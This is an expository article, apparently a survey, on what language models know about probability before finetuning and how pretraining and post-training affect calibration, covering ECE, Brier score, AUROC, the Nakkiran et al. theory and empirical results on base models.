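# What language models know about probability before finetuning, and how it affects their calibration afterwards

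## What it means for a language model to know a probability

A language model is a program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. A chatbot writes its reply by drawing repeatedly from these probabilities. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. This matters because a user who cannot check an answer has little besides the model's apparent confidence by which to judge it.

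A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then finetune it to follow instructions and answer questions. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) finetuned GPT-3 to state its confidence and suggested that later work try models with "a better grasp of probability before being finetuned". A grasp of probability could mean several things, and a model can have some of them without the others.

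### From next-token prediction to a chatbot

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their sum, which gives the output distribution: positive numbers that add up to 1. An answer y of t tokens then has a probability, given the prompt x, equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities:

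p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The answer probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the answer, given the question and the preceding tokens. For a multiple-choice question, it can be the probability of a single token, such as "B". Long answers have very small probabilities even when they are good, so researchers often take the t-th root, where t is the number of tokens, before comparing answers of different lengths.

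Pretraining, the first phase of training, adjusts the network's weights to make real text probable. It approximately minimises the average of −log p(xₖ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₖ) over the training text, where xₖ₊₁ is the token that came next (notation from *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, 2026). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not finetuned.

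A post-trained model is a base model that has been finetuned with examples, preferences or rewards. Supervised finetuning trains the model further on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. Preference training pushes the model towards answers that people, or a reward model used in their place, prefer. Its best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In mathematics and other fields where a program can check the result, developers also use reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, which depends only on whether the answer is right. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) briefly describes these stages.

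The word "base" can be misleading in this literature. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, use "Base" for whatever checkpoint they started from, including Gemma-3-it and Llama-3.2-Instruct, which Google and Meta had already post-trained. Even a true base model can have trained on text that resembles an assistant's work. The K2 Team's report on its six open models, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and post-training. This stage keeps the next-token objective but adds instruction following and transcripts of AI agents at work, formatted in the model's chat template. The pretraining corpus also contains some instruction-style data. When a recent base model answers questions with sensible confidence, it may therefore have learned to do so partly from this data and not only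 from ordinary web text.

### Where the confidence comes from

Measuring calibration requires, for each question, a confidence and a judgment of whether the answer was right. The benchmark usually provides the judgment. The confidence can come from several sources, and the choice of source affects the measured calibration.

Answer probability is the most direct source of information about a model's confidence, but it measures confidence in a particular wording. A model asked for the capital of France might divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so each string gets a low probability even though all three name the same city. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Meaning-level confidence is the share of answers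 in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", it is 70%.

Stated confidence is a probability or confidence word that the model writes in its reply. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the model answers 952 − 55 with 897 and writes "Confidence: 61%" on the next line. This is the only one of these measures that ordinary users see. The model generates it token by token, like the rest of its text, and nothing in the architecture ties the "61%" to the probability that the output layer gave to "897". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that either the stated confidence or the output probability can be well calibrated while the other is not.

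### Calibration and discrimination

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin Bₘ by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

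The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and attaches a confidence of 70% to every answer. Confidence equals accuracy, so the calibration error is zero, but the 30 wrong answers can't be distinguished from the right ones by their confidence. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 for each right answer and 0.7² = 0.49 for each wrong one, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

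Another model might also get 70 right, but give 95% confidence on 60 questions, of which it gets 57 right, and 32.5% on the other 40, of which it gets 13 right. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the calibration error is again zero. The Brier score falls to about 0.116 because the model is less confident on the questions where it makes most of its errors. A third model might give the same answers in the same two groups, but with confidences of 99% and 80%. It ranks the questions just as well, but its confidences are much too high.

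| Confidence | Right answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 95% on 60, 32.5% on 40 | 57 of 60, 13 of 40 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.116 |
| 99% on 60, 80% on 40 | 57 of 60, 13 of 40 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.207 |

The inflated model scores barely better than the one that always gives 70%, although its confidences carry far more usable information. Simply relabelling its two confidence levels would lower its Brier score to 0.116, which no relabelling could do for the constant model. A paper that reports only one of these numbers can therefore mislead. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Here the uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, fixed by the 70% accuracy. Resolution, which measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the average, lowers the inflated model's score by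 0.094, but miscalibration raises it by 0.091.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. If an answer is right with probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score. Expected calibration error (ECE) lacks this property, because a model can bring it to zero by reporting its overall accuracy every time. ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

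### Five things that "knowing probabilities" can mean

In the simplest sense, a language model knows a probability if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often they are correct. For example, a model that gives its chosen option 80% on each of 200 exam questions meets this standard if it gets about 160 right, regardless of what it would write if asked how sure it was. The same test extends to free-text answers by measuring the model's confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording.

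A model may also have an internal signal of whether an answer is right that doesn't show in its output. Researchers look for this signal with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the network's internal activations. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave six base models true and false negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six models. In its output, however, the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B ranked false statements above true ones more often than not, with a score that converts to an AUROC of about 0.27. Supervised finetuning raised the score to its maximum. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B did not have this problem. Because a probe learns from labelled examples, its success shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model uses it.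 The experimenter also supplied the statements, whereas calibration concerns answers that the model itself produces.

Knowledge of real-world frequencies is different again, because the correct answer for a single case may be an intermediate probability. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, took records from a US Census survey and asked models whether each person earned more than $50,000. People with identical records differ in income, so even a perfect forecaster would often have to answer 40% or 60%. The base model Llama 3 70B ranked high earners above low earners better than a logistic regression the researchers had fitted to 1.5 million records, with an area under the curve of 0.86 against 0.79. But the language model's calibration error was 0.20, compared with 0.03 for the regression. The post-trained version of Llama 3 70B had the same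 area under the curve and a higher calibration error, 0.27. The model was better at ranking people by income than at estimating how many earned more than $50,000, at least as measured by its multiple-choice probabilities.

Knowing a probability can also mean understanding probability words and numbers, for example that "likely" means more than "possible", or that a stated 80% should move a judgement by a particular amount. In another part of his study, Laubrock asked models whether a text was written by a human or an AI, after telling them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Changing the figure from 20% to 80% raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal observer's log-odds would rise by ln 16 ≈ 2.77. In the six base models they rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six overshot, with rises of 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the increase after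 post-training reflects more extreme log-odds in general, and the size of the effect changed with the wording of the sentence that gave the percentage. Still, neither group shifted its answers by the amount the percentages imply.

Finally, a model might draw samples at a stated rate, for instance by producing a 1 in 30% of separate replies when the prompt asks for that. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, was good at judging whether 100 computer-generated coin flips fitted a candidate bias. When it produced the flips itself, its samples leaned towards ones and failed the same check at nearly every bias except 0 and 1. Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" for this match between a requested distribution and a model's output. This is a legitimate use of the word, but it doesn't measure whether the model's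 answers are correct.

These abilities can conflict. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. To guess the next flip, a model should put all its probability on heads, which is right 60% of the time. Spreading its guesses 60/40 would be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. To simulate the coin, however, the model should spread its outputs 60/40. To continue a story about a coin flip, it should follow how often writers say "heads", which may match neither of the other two distributions. All three tasks use the same output layer, so a lopsided output distribution doesn't prove that the model is ignorant of the coin's bias, and a 60/40 split is a mistake if the user wanted the best guess.

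### Before finetuning and after

The first question is which of these abilities a base model already has, and how well developed they are. Only tests on true base models can answer it, which rules out many studies that use the word "base" loosely.

The second is whether that starting point changes the calibration a model reaches after supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning. A natural way to study this is to compare checkpoints of one model from different stages of training, such as those released with the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which cover every major stage. A chat format can shift the answers by itself, so Laubrock gave the base and post-trained versions identical plain prompts. Following one model can show whether a training stage improved or damaged calibration, but not whether a base model with a better grasp of probability would have ended up with different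 calibration. Testing that requires giving the same finetuning to several base models that differ in how well they grasp probability, which is done far less often.

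## Why predicting text should produce calibrated answers

The pretraining loss depends only on the probability of each next token, and a token is often just a fragment of one of many ways to word an answer. The loss therefore doesn't directly measure whether a model's confidence in an answer matches its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues still give a reason to expect a base model to be calibrated, even about the meaning of a whole reply. If its confidence were systematically off, a simple adjustment to its output would lower the loss, and training should already have made that adjustment.

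### The cost of a confidence gap

If a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by moving some probability to the other answers whenever its confidence is 70%. It could do this without learning new facts or identifying which of its answers are wrong.

Suppose the model cuts the favourite answer to 60% and shares out the freed probability among the other answers in proportion to what they already had. Every wording of the favourite now has 6/7 of its old probability, and every wording of another answer has 4/3. On the 60% of questions where the favourite is right, the loss rises by ln(7/6) ≈ 0.154. On the other 40% it falls by ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288. The average change is

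0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023

so the adjustment pays. Cutting the favourite to 50% would save only about 0.002, because the model would then be underconfident. The loss is lowest at exactly 60%.

The saving shrinks much faster than the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model with 61% confidence and 60% accuracy could save only about 0.0002 per question, roughly a hundredth as much as in the first case. Training therefore corrects large errors in confidence strongly and small ones only weakly, so by this argument we should expect good but not perfect calibration.

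### Grouping answers by meaning

This adjustment has to apply to an answer in all its wordings, so the theory needs a rule for sorting replies. Nakkiran and colleagues call it the collapsing function, B. It takes a question x and a reply z and returns one of K classes. The model's probability for class k is the total probability of all the replies that B puts there:

πₓ(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every reply z with B(x, z) = k

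The model's top class is the one with the largest total probability, and that total is the model's confidence, v. A model is calibrated with respect to B if, among the questions where its confidence is v, the reference answer falls in the top class for a fraction v of them. When B groups replies by meaning, meaning-level confidence estimates v from 50 samples.

B doesn't have to track meaning for the mathematics to hold. If B returns the letter of a multiple-choice answer, the definition reduces to the ordinary calibration of answer probabilities. B could also return the language of the reply or its first letter. A model may be calibrated for some of these functions and not others, and the theory is meant to explain which.

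An adjustment is a function τ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each confidence level v. The model multiplies the probability of every reply in its favourite class by e^τ(v), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example above, the multiplier is 0.643 (τ ≈ −0.44). The favourite's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other answers stay at a combined 0.30. Dividing both by their sum, 0.75, gives 60% and 40%.

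Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to B if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its average loss, a property they call local loss optimality. The theorem holds for any model, any B and any distribution of questions, as long as calibration and loss are measured on the same distribution.

The proof looks at what happens when the model applies a very small part of an adjustment. The loss then changes at a rate equal to the average of

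τ(v) × (v − r)

where r is 1 if the favourite answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the group with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, this average is 0.1 × τ(0.7), so a small negative τ lowers the loss. If accuracy equals confidence at every level, the average is zero whatever τ is. Larger adjustments can't help in that case either, because the loss is a convex function of the adjustment and a flat point of a convex function is its minimum. A more general version of the theorem covers imperfect models: a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments can save it very little loss.

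The idea comes from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which proved the equivalence for predictors of yes-or-no outcomes. A language model is a harder case because it never directly outputs its confidence in a meaning. That confidence is implicit in the probabilities it assigns to a vast number of possible replies.

### Making the adjustment one token at a time

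A language model cannot rescale whole replies directly, since it only controls the probability of the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore worked out what the adjustment looks like token by token:

new p(token) ∝ old p(token) × [1 + (e^τ(v) − 1) × g]

Here g is the probability that the reply ends up in the favourite class if it continues with this token. With the multiplier of 0.643, the bracket equals 1 − 0.357g.

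Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and 70% of the model's replies would name Canberra, with the rest naming Sydney. The model could begin its reply in four ways:

| First token | Old probability | g: chance that the reply will name Canberra | Bracket | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| "It's" | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| "The" | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
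| "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The tokens "It's" and "The" do not commit the reply to either city, so their probabilities stay the same. For replies that begin this way, the adjustment comes later, when the model reaches the name of the city and gives Canberra 60% where it used to give 70%. The new total for Canberra is 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.60, as intended. (This particular adjustment makes the answer worse, since the capital is Canberra. It lowers the loss on average over all the questions where the model has 70% confidence.)

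Once g is available, the formula is simple to compute. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small arithmetic circuit with a fixed number of layers, added on top of the network, could carry out any such adjustment. Computing g is harder because the model has to predict what its own reply will say.

The central condition of the theory is therefore that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers, grouped by meaning, before it writes anything. It does not have to know which answer is correct. A model that has never seen a minor politician's birthday can still meet the condition if it can predict that its replies would scatter over many dates. A model might also fail the condition even though it usually reaches the right answer to a long calculation, because it can't foresee the result before it starts.

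### What is proved and what is assumed

The equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality is fully proved. The token-by-token result is also proved, but it shows only that a small circuit for the adjustment exists, not that training would find one. The link between the two is an assumption, stated informally by Nakkiran and colleagues, that pretraining has already taught a base model any loss-lowering adjustment it could easily learn.

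Minimising a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, does not by itself guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve. In their example, two classes are equally common, with points from the first spread evenly between −3 and 1 and points from the second spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. An S-curve can't follow these steps, so the logistic regression with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated. A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

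Logistic regression fails here because it cannot express the adjustment that would correct its output. Large neural networks are flexible enough that a few extra layers could implement a simple remapping of confidence, so a network whose loss could still be lowered this way would not be well trained. Błasiok and colleagues offer this argument as a heuristic, and they prove a version of it for idealised training that finds the global minimum of loss plus a complexity penalty.

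The assumption must also hold for new text, since calibration concerns questions outside the training set. This may explain why language models differ from the image classifiers of the 2010s, many of which were overconfident. Developers trained those classifiers on small datasets, repeating the same images until the classifiers fit them almost perfectly. They often continued while the loss on new images was rising, because they cared about accuracy. Developers often pretrain language models with about one pass over a huge corpus, and they closely watch the loss on held-out text.

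Two other results make the assumption more plausible without proving it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a cruder adjustment that multiplies the probability of every text whose probability exceeds some threshold by a factor s, then rescales. At s = 1, the slope of the loss equals the difference between the total probability the model gives those texts and their share of the training distribution. If the difference isn't zero, a small change to s in one direction lowers the loss. The derivation is short and general, but it constrains only the average at a single threshold, so errors on individual texts can still cancel out.

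*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a much stronger statement for recurrent neural networks, an older architecture that reads text through a fixed-size memory. If a test of limited size can tell the next k tokens of the model's output from the next k tokens of real text, the model could lower its loss by giving less probability to whatever the test flags. Cao and Vempala show that if one keeps training slightly larger networks until the loss stops falling noticeably, no such test can beat chance by more than a small margin. Their proof assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at each size, which ordinary training does not guarantee, and it doesn't cover transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

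### Tests on base and post-trained models

The theory makes three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer immediately. Post-trained models may not be calibrated if their later training used something other than the log loss. Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration even in a base model, because the model often can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations. They used base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions that its creators selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). All four datasets have open-ended rather than multiple-choice questions.

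Each prompt contained five solved examples, which also set the style of the reply: a short phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers measured meaning-level confidence from 50 replies to each question and counted the question as right if the most common answer matched the reference. They grouped the replies by simple text matching for short and reasoned answers to maths problems, and used a post-trained Qwen3 14B model to extract and compare answers in the other cases.

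Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031, measured with a smoothed version of ECE. For full-sentence answers, the solved examples deliberately used varied sentence structures so that a model would phrase the same answer in many ways. The models were still well calibrated, which would be hard to explain if base models were calibrated only about particular strings.

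Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training or training on correctness rewards, because neither minimises log loss on reference text, but it does not imply that post-training must cause miscalibration. In the conference version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, whereas in the earlier abstract they named reinforcement learning.

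One comparison of training stages used three models from the same lineage: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version with supervised finetuning, and a version with supervised finetuning followed by DPO. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated, while the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since supervised finetuning keeps the log loss and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one lineage. The theory also predicts calibration only on the kind of text a model was optimised for, so supervised finetuning on unrelated examples could still harm calibration.

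If calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers, models that are worse at predicting them should be worse calibrated. In the most direct test of this, Nakkiran and colleagues added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained each adapter to read a GSM8K question and immediately produce the final answer that the original model would give, using 50 sampled answers per question as training data. When the original model reasoned step by step, the adapter had to predict the result without the reasoning.

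The adapters never saw the correct answers, except where the model itself had produced them. Their score was the distance between their predictions and the original model's distribution of answers on held-out questions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match). Five models and three answer styles gave 15 cases. The original model was well calibrated in the cases where the adapter predicted its answers well. The cases with high prediction error and high calibration error were those with step-by-step reasoning and the one where the 0.5B model answered in sentences.

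This supports the theory and, usefully, shows that one can anticipate miscalibration without an answer key. But 15 cases on one question set is a small sample, and most of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and immediate answers, which differ in other ways too. The small model that failed on sentences is valuable evidence because reasoning can't explain its poor calibration, but it is only one case.

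### Why reasoning made base models underconfident

On both maths sets, the base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. They were calibrated when they had to answer the same kinds of question immediately, so mathematics itself isn't the cause.

The way the experiment defines confidence and accuracy explains the direction of the error. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 reasoned replies reach the correct answer, and the other 20 contain slips and reach various wrong answers. The correct answer is the most common one, so the experiment marks the question as right, with a confidence of 60%. If this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence stays near 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues describe roughly this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but its share of the replies was well below 100%.

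The model in this example is underconfident if we judge the answer chosen by a vote among its replies. But a single reply has a 60% chance of being right, so 60% is accurate for a user who draws only one.

Training could in principle close the gap by making each reply more likely to reach the most common answer. To do this, the model would have to predict from the first tokens which answer its reasoning will usually reach, and whether a particular opening leads there. On a hard problem it can't predict this before doing the working, because finding the answer takes more computation than an immediate reply allows. Reasoning improves accuracy by providing that extra computation. The theory explains why the gap can survive training, but it doesn't predict underconfidence specifically. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

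### Why model size made little difference

Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered immediately. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely publish the details of training. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were generally well calibrated. Earlier studies had found that larger base models are better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so the result may depend on how researchers measure confidence.

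The theory requires only that a model can predict its own replies, so a small model can be calibrated even though it knows fewer answers. If it doesn't know who won a minor cycling race in 1954, its guesses are spread over many names and its confidence in each is low. A larger model may give the right name most of the time, which makes it far more useful but not necessarily better calibrated.

### Where the theory stops

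The theory applies to the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, not to the confidence it states in words. A base model that writes "Confidence: 80%" has been trained to predict what a person would write there, and that percentage may have little to do with how often the model is right.

A base model's answer probabilities can be much better calibrated than the percentages it writes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The calibration error of their answer probabilities was between 0.04 and 0.10. When the same models had to write a percentage instead, the error was between 0.17 and 0.52. Part of the difference may arise because the models were asked about each of the four options in turn.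 Three of the four are wrong, so a habit of writing high percentages adds a lot of error.

The theorem also leaves a gap for unfamiliar questions, because it strictly implies calibration only on the distribution that training optimised, and no developer pretrains a model on GSM8K alone. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining text is varied enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each of their question sets. To be calibrated on each set, the model must also be able to tell the sets apart. If it can't, overconfidence on trivia could cancel underconfidence on maths, and no adjustment available to the model would lower its total loss. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the argument to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most web pages repeat a myth, the model lowers its loss by confidently repeating it.

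The theory also covers only the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. If a model gives 40% to its top answer and 30% to another, the theory gives reason to expect the 40% to be calibrated, but not the 30%. Calibrating every answer at once would require many more adjustments, one for each pattern of probabilities across the answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect a model to learn them all.

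The theory also doesn't imply that a model learns how often events happen in the world. The log loss compares a model's predictions with text, and text is not a random sample of events. If newspapers report nearly every plane crash and almost no safe landings, a model that predicts newspapers perfectly will give crashes a high probability in that context. This is less of a problem for calibration on trivia, because the answer in the text is usually the true one.

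### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

A model that matches its training text well can still invent facts, and under certain conditions it must. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from any rule, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes ideal, error-free training data and a model that generates text without a prompt. It also defines calibration differently from the section above. In the paper's definition, statements that the model generates with probability z should, on average, make up a share z of natural text.

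The argument begins with facts that occur exactly once in the training data. By a classic result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, their share of the data approximates the chance that the next fact from the same source will be one that has never appeared before. Suppose that 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once. Then about 20% of the birthday facts in fresh text would be new, and a calibrated model has to reserve roughly that much probability for birthdays it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and for every person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. Almost all of the reserved probability therefore goes to false statements. In general, and with high probability,

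rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as false possibilities outnumber true ones. The result assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound, with weaker assumptions, becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

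The bound does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, and it gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times. It also does not make falsehoods inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know", and observe that a program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never invent anything. Such a program would predict text very badly. Developers can therefore reduce falsehoods after pretraining, but doing so makes the model somewhat less calibrated in this sense.

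The two theories are compatible because a model can give a false reply with low confidence. A base model that spreads its guesses about an unknown birthday evenly over the year has a meaning-level confidence of about 0.3% in each date, which is well calibrated. Each reply still names one date, almost always the wrong one, and a person who reads only that reply can't see how much other replies would have varied.

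*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports simulations that support the predicted trade-off. The rate of falsehoods rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in training. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the models noticeably less calibrated and in some cases halved the rate of falsehoods.

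## How accurate base models' answer probabilities are

Researchers measured the calibration of pretrained models years before they had a theory of it. The first two results, both from 2020, seem to conflict. One paper found that pretrained models were well calibrated, while the other found that GPT-3's confidence could differ from its accuracy by 24 percentage points.

### The disagreement of 2020

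Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same, and which of four sentences best continues a scene. Their calibration errors (ECE) were between 0.018 and 0.027, rising to between 0.036 and 0.126 on harder datasets for the same tasks.

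Desai and Durrett finetuned each of these models on labelled examples of its task before testing it, so they were not base models. The paper calls them "pre-trained" and says they were used "out-of-the-box", which means only that their probabilities weren't corrected after finetuning. The low errors are therefore for models that had supervised finetuning with a log loss and were tested on the same kind of data.

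Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the MMLU exam in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* and used it to test a base model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They showed GPT-3 each question with four lettered options, read off the probabilities of the tokens A to D, and compared average confidence with accuracy in each subject. Without solved examples in the prompt, the gap reached 24 points, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects was 0.63. With up to five examples, the largest gap was 14 points and the correlation was 0.81. GPT-3 was very confident in some wrong answers. When asked how many chromosomes a human somatic cell contains, it assigned a probability of 97.5% to 23, which is the number of pairs.

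Some of these gaps are noise. In a subject with 100 questions, the fewest of any subject in the exam, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 5 points, but it can't explain a gap of 24 points. GPT-3 was poorly calibrated on parts of the exam. This doesn't contradict Desai and Durrett's result, which concerns finetuned models on familiar tasks.

### Lettered options and larger models

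Later base models did much better on the same exam, and it is harder to explain why. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported that Gopher, a base model from DeepMind, was well calibrated on MMLU. This prompted researchers at Anthropic to try a range of question formats on their own base models, which had 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. Their paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), was the most thorough of the early studies.

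The best format tested lists the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and takes the probability of each letter as the model's confidence. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated across the multiple-choice tasks of BIG Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups. The same was true on MMLU and on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for the models. Calibration was good even without solved examples in the prompt, and it improved with them and with model size.

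BIG Bench's own format lists the options without letters, so the model has to write out its choice in full. Calibration was worse in this format, where the probability of an answer can be split among several wordings instead of going to a single letter.

The large models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where Nakkiran and colleagues expect their argument for calibration to fail. This may be because the prompt lists the answer options, so the correct answer appears beside a myth that the model might repeat in free text.

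The answer format can't explain GPT-3's poor calibration, however, because Hendrycks and colleagues also used lettered options. Parameter count alone can't explain it either, because Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was better calibrated at less than a third of GPT-3's size. GPT-3 may have been a weaker model for its size. Given five examples, it answered only 44% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

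The two studies also measured calibration differently. Hendrycks and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy subject by subject, while Kadavath and colleagues pooled the whole exam, which lets overconfidence in some subjects cancel out underconfidence in others. The published results don't show how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from pooling.

### Judging one answer at a time

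A model can choose among four options just by comparing them with each other. To test whether it could also judge each answer separately, Kadavath and colleagues first replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, even after seeing 20 solved examples.

A true-or-false question worked better. The prompt contained a question and a proposed answer, followed by the choices (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model assigns to (A) is called P(True). When the proposed answers were an even mix of right and wrong options from BIG Bench, the largest model's P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

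Models were worse at judging their own answers, probably because a model tends to produce answers that it also rates as plausible. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped with short answers, but helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to maths problems. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this difference grew with model size.

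### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues then tested whether a model could predict from the question alone if it would answer correctly. This required finetuning, so the results don't describe pure base models. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and calculated the share that were correct. They added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict that share, which they call P(IK), for "I know".

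The table shows the largest model's results, first after training on trivia alone, then after training on the first four tasks listed. Each cell shows AUROC, then the Brier score.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
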